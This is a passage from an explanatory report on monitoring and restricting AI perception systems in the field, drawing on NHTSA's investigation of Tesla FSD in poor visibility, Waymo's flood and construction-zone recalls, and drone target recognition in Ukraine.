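Here 84% of the stops are justified. In a region where night and snow made up only 2% of encounters, only about one in four of the same monitor's stops would be justified. Operators might then start to ignore it or switch it off.

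### Enforcing a limit on use

A limit on use keeps the system in the part of its operating envelope that testers have covered. The people or software enforcing the limit must be able to tell when the system reaches the edge of that tested part.

| Who enforces the limit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own software | The recogniser won't start below 300 metres of visibility | The monitor may not detect the condition |
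| The user | Orders forbid drone crews to rely on it in snow | The crew may not notice, or may be under pressure to continue |
| The owner of a fleet | A robotaxi company closes some roads to its cars in heavy rain | Forecasts and maps can be wrong |
| A commander or regulator | The army permits the recogniser only in named regions | Decisions can take weeks or months |

Designers also have to decide what a system does when it reaches the limits set for its use. A car can slow down and pull over if there is a safe place. The recogniser's drone can go on filming and pass the video to a person, but the screen must state that recognition is off, because otherwise that person could take the lack of detections to mean the field is empty. A munition in flight has fewer options. Directive 3000.09 allows two, stopping the engagement or asking the operator, and asking requires a working radio link.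 Some limits have to apply early, since a drone 20 minutes from base has to turn back before snow arrives.

Banning the recogniser at night and in snow would exclude 25% of the trucks in the log but 43% of the flight hours. It would also deprive developers of the data they need to improve the recogniser in those conditions. They can still collect data by running it on flights in snow, recording its outputs without showing them to the crew, and later comparing them with what people found.

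### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

Road vehicles have the best-documented field record, partly because US manufacturers must report certain crashes to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, drives the car under human supervision and uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a runtime monitor meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system.

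NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and the agency's later documents give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A fatal crash occurs with FSD in use |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of that crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to the monitor |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, citing four crashes |
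| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, citing nine crashes, one of them fatal |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA asks Tesla for more data by 12 August |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of the 24 answers |

When the investigation was upgraded, NHTSA (2026) estimated that it covered 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first phase. The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, and the defect remains an allegation.

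In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis found that the update, which improved monitoring, might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

The failure rate of Tesla's FSD in fog, dust or glare can't be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, because nobody has published how far those cars drove on FSD in such conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. If one mile in 100 involves such conditions, dividing the crashes by all miles would give a crash rate 100 times too low. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting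 of crashes. Reuters' *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* (2026) reports that, in a separate investigation, Tesla asked for more time to go through thousands of records by hand.

Larger crash totals are also hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The record could reflect worse software, more cars, more miles driven or more complete reporting. Establishing whether a crash belongs in the count can also take time. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

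The July request is a good model of what a regulator or buyer should ask for. NHTSA wants to know:

- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- how often the monitor was right and wrong, with separate counts for false alarms and missed conditions
- how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the monitor
- how long the monitor takes to recognise a condition and alert the driver

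A crash counts if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, even if the system handed control back two seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to supply the details of each crash, but the mileage, the detection distances and the monitor's error counts were still due by 12 August.

FSD relies on the driver to enforce the limit on its use, so the driver has to know what that limit is. NHTSA asks Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers can miss real warnings more easily.

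### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its cars the same day, its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April, and the company filed the report on 6 May. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all with the defect.

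The car's perception worked, at least in part, but the car made the wrong decision about what to do next. A test of flood water detection alone would have counted this encounter as a success.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In May it was still developing the final remedy. This kind of limit somewhat reduces availability because it also excludes roads that stay dry on the day, and Waymo's report does not include the number of trips lost. The limit might not help when a water main bursts in fine weather.

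Waymo could limit the use of every car in its fleet within a day because it owns them all. Tesla's customers own their cars and supervise the driving themselves. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't know which of those cars had Tesla's latest measure against glare.

Another Waymo recall came after some cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or they didn't recognise the zone. If a car doesn't recognise a construction zone, a rule against entering one has no effect, so the limit has to come from outside the car, for instance from a list of closures.

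### Field reports from Ukraine

There appears to be no public record for recognition software in Ukraine comparable to the one for road vehicles. The best-known figure is a 2026 estimate by Ihor Matviyuk, a drone maker, that "less than half of the targets" are captured. He has no obvious commercial reason to make his own field look worse, which gives the estimate some weight. But it can't serve as a measured miss rate, because he gave neither a number of targets nor a definition of "capture".

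Matviyuk blames camouflage, which could plausibly have an effect that large. If a system captured 90% of targets in the open and 15% of camouflaged ones, and 60% of targets were camouflaged, it would capture 45% overall. These numbers are invented, and many others would fit his statement just as well. The closest official data are the Pentagon's older accuracy figures for Maven, a different system.

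Ukrainian companies also limit use. According to Air Force Times, Matviyuk and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times said a person always makes the final decision to strike. That practice may not be universal. Homeland Security News Wire describes a 10 June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had used ten drones to find and attack targets without a person in the loop. The account comes from drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said the drones had been cut off from their communications link. It gives no count of misses or wrong targets. Even if all ten drones had correctly identified a target, that result would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 26%.

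A drone unit could roughly measure its software's miss rate without visiting the target. Its analysts could choose recorded flights at random, search the video for vehicles, and note whether each one was camouflaged and whether the software marked it. They would overlook the best-hidden vehicles, so the result would be a lower limit on the miss rate if their identifications were correct.

### Acting on a field result

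The first sign of a problem may appear before any ground truth is available. If the share of encounters that the monitor stops rises from 24% to 35% in a month, either the conditions or the sensors have changed, and the tester should find out which.

Once an audit has supplied ground truth, the tester compares it with the earlier claim. Suppose the army permits the vehicle recogniser only on clear and hazy days, where its expected miss rate is 4.7%. An audit of 200 independent trucks finds 20 misses. If the 4.7% rate were correct, the chance of 20 or more misses would be about 0.1%, so the tester should reject that rate. Analysts then review the images and find that 12 of the missed trucks stood under a new kind of patterned net.

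The net becomes a new level of the concealment factor. If trucks under it are always parked, it adds 18 pairs of levels and 432 full combinations to the list. The flood Waymo encountered would similarly add water on the road to a list, paired with the speed limit because the defect appeared on faster roads.

The 12 images are then added to the suite of past failures, which later versions must pass. To estimate the miss rate for trucks under such nets, the tester needs new images of them, taken on different days and in different places, whether or not the recogniser detects the trucks. The tester also estimates how often such nets occur and recalculates the field rate.

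The army should limit the system's use before this work is finished. The monitor can't detect a net that looks like grass, so the limit has to depend on something the army knows from other sources, such as which enemy units have the nets. Where those units operate, commanders shouldn't treat a map that shows no trucks as evidence that none are there.

When the developer retrains the recogniser, the limit stays in place until the new version passes its own tests. Areej points out that certification is less meaningful for systems that keep learning after deployment. A buyer can require the developer to freeze each version long enough to test it.

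A field result can also widen the permitted use. If silent running over a winter confirms that the recogniser finds 40% of trucks in snow with few false alarms, the army could let crews use it in snow as an extra check alongside a person searching the video, but not in place of that person.
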